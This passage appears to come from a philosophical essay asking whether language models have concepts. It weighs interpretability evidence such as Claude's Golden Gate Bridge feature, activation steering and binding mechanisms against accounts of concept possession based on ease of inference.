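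1. The feature is sensitive to the bridge. It becomes active in response to phrases such as "the colored bridge in SF", in many languages, and to pictures of the bridge.
2. It is specific to the bridge. A feature for bridges or famous landmarks would also respond to all these inputs, but this one reaches its highest levels only when the input concerns the Golden Gate Bridge.
3. It affects what the model does. When researchers forced the feature to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, it answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge.
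4. It can be active correctly or incorrectly. Beckmann and Queloz suggest that other people's assessments could supply this standard, or else the function that training has given the feature.

The networks that sorted daxes show that being sensitive and specific is not enough. Their internal activity carried information about layout that generalised to new classes, but they could still tell the layouts apart after that information was erased. A researcher who had only read the information with a probe would have concluded, perhaps wrongly, that the networks used HORIZONTAL to recognise a dax.

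The experiment with the forced feature is better evidence, but it shows what the feature can do at a strength it never normally reaches. A person who couldn't stop thinking about the Golden Gate Bridge would mention it constantly, but wouldn't claim to be it, as the model did. The feature might make the model more likely to produce words about the bridge without being a component of thoughts about it. In similar experiments on a small model, Gemma 3 4B, Chlapanis and colleagues amplified a feature connected with social life, which raised the share of social answers in the model's lists by 14.7 percentage points. But they treat this only as a check on what the feature does, because amplification overrides the way the model normally works.

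Millière and Buckner describe a more convincing test, in which researchers try to correct a model's mistake by changing its internal state. Suppose a model uses a plural verb with a singular subject, and a probe finds that its internal state encodes the subject as plural. Researchers can change that state to singular and leave everything else alone. If the model then picks the right verb, the wrong state probably caused the mistake. Similarly, if a model mistakes another red bridge for the Golden Gate, researchers could lower the Golden Gate feature and check whether the model stops making the mistake.

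We would still have to know which cases are mistakes. Another of Claude's features responds to trains, ferries, tunnels and wormholes, and Beckmann and Queloz describe it as a feature for transit infrastructure. The response to wormholes is an error if the feature stands for transit infrastructure, but correct if it stands for ways of getting from one place to another. Finding the feature does not solve this problem, which is the same one raised by the pigeon and the goat.

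Even a feature that passed every such test might not be a concept, because concepts are components of thoughts. "The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" could activate the same features for DOG, MAN and BITING. A model that had only these features, all active at once, could not represent who bit whom, so the old objection to associationism would apply to it.

There is some evidence that language models do more than this. Millière and Buckner cite work by Feng and Steinhardt, who found that on certain tasks models give a thing and its property a shared internal tag, which records that they belong together. A system would need this kind of mechanism to have thoughts with components. But to credit Claude with the concept GOLDEN GATE BRIDGE, someone would still have to show that the bridge feature takes part in such a mechanism.

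Beckmann and Queloz place concepts on the lowest of three levels of understanding. On the next level, a model connects its features to represent facts, such as that Michael Jordan is a basketball player. This usefully organises the experiments, but it makes concepts look too independent of thoughts. If possessing a concept means being able to have thoughts that contain it, a system has no concepts until it can connect its features in this way.

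### What the results mean for ease

If having a concept consists in making certain transitions easily, and ease means probability, then experimenters can come close to measuring whether a model has a concept. But the results for a single model vary with the prompt. GPT-4 can get from Mary Lee Pfeiffer to her son, Tom Cruise, when the prompt states the relationship, but it usually fails at such steps when the prompt doesn't. Chatbots connect abstract words with feelings much less often when they aren't asked about feelings. Anyone who defines possession by ease has to say which of these circumstances count.

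They also have to say which transitions count. Nobody needs to know who Tom Cruise's mother is to have a concept of him, so most of the failures concern steps that no one would include in a possession condition. None of these experiments measured the step from "p and q" to p, which Peacocke and Båve do include. A current language model would almost certainly take that step whenever asked, but we can't tell from the probability of the step whether it is an inference.

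If possession requires something other than ease, the results are less conclusive. They give some support to the claim that models recombine what they have learned, but they conflict on whether a single state underlies many transitions. A more direct experiment would alter a model's supposed DOG state and check whether its answers about dogs all change together while its answers about cats stay the same. The dog questions would include what is not a dog and what would happen if a dog got into the garden. Even a clear success would not show that the model was committed to any of those answers in Brandom's sense.
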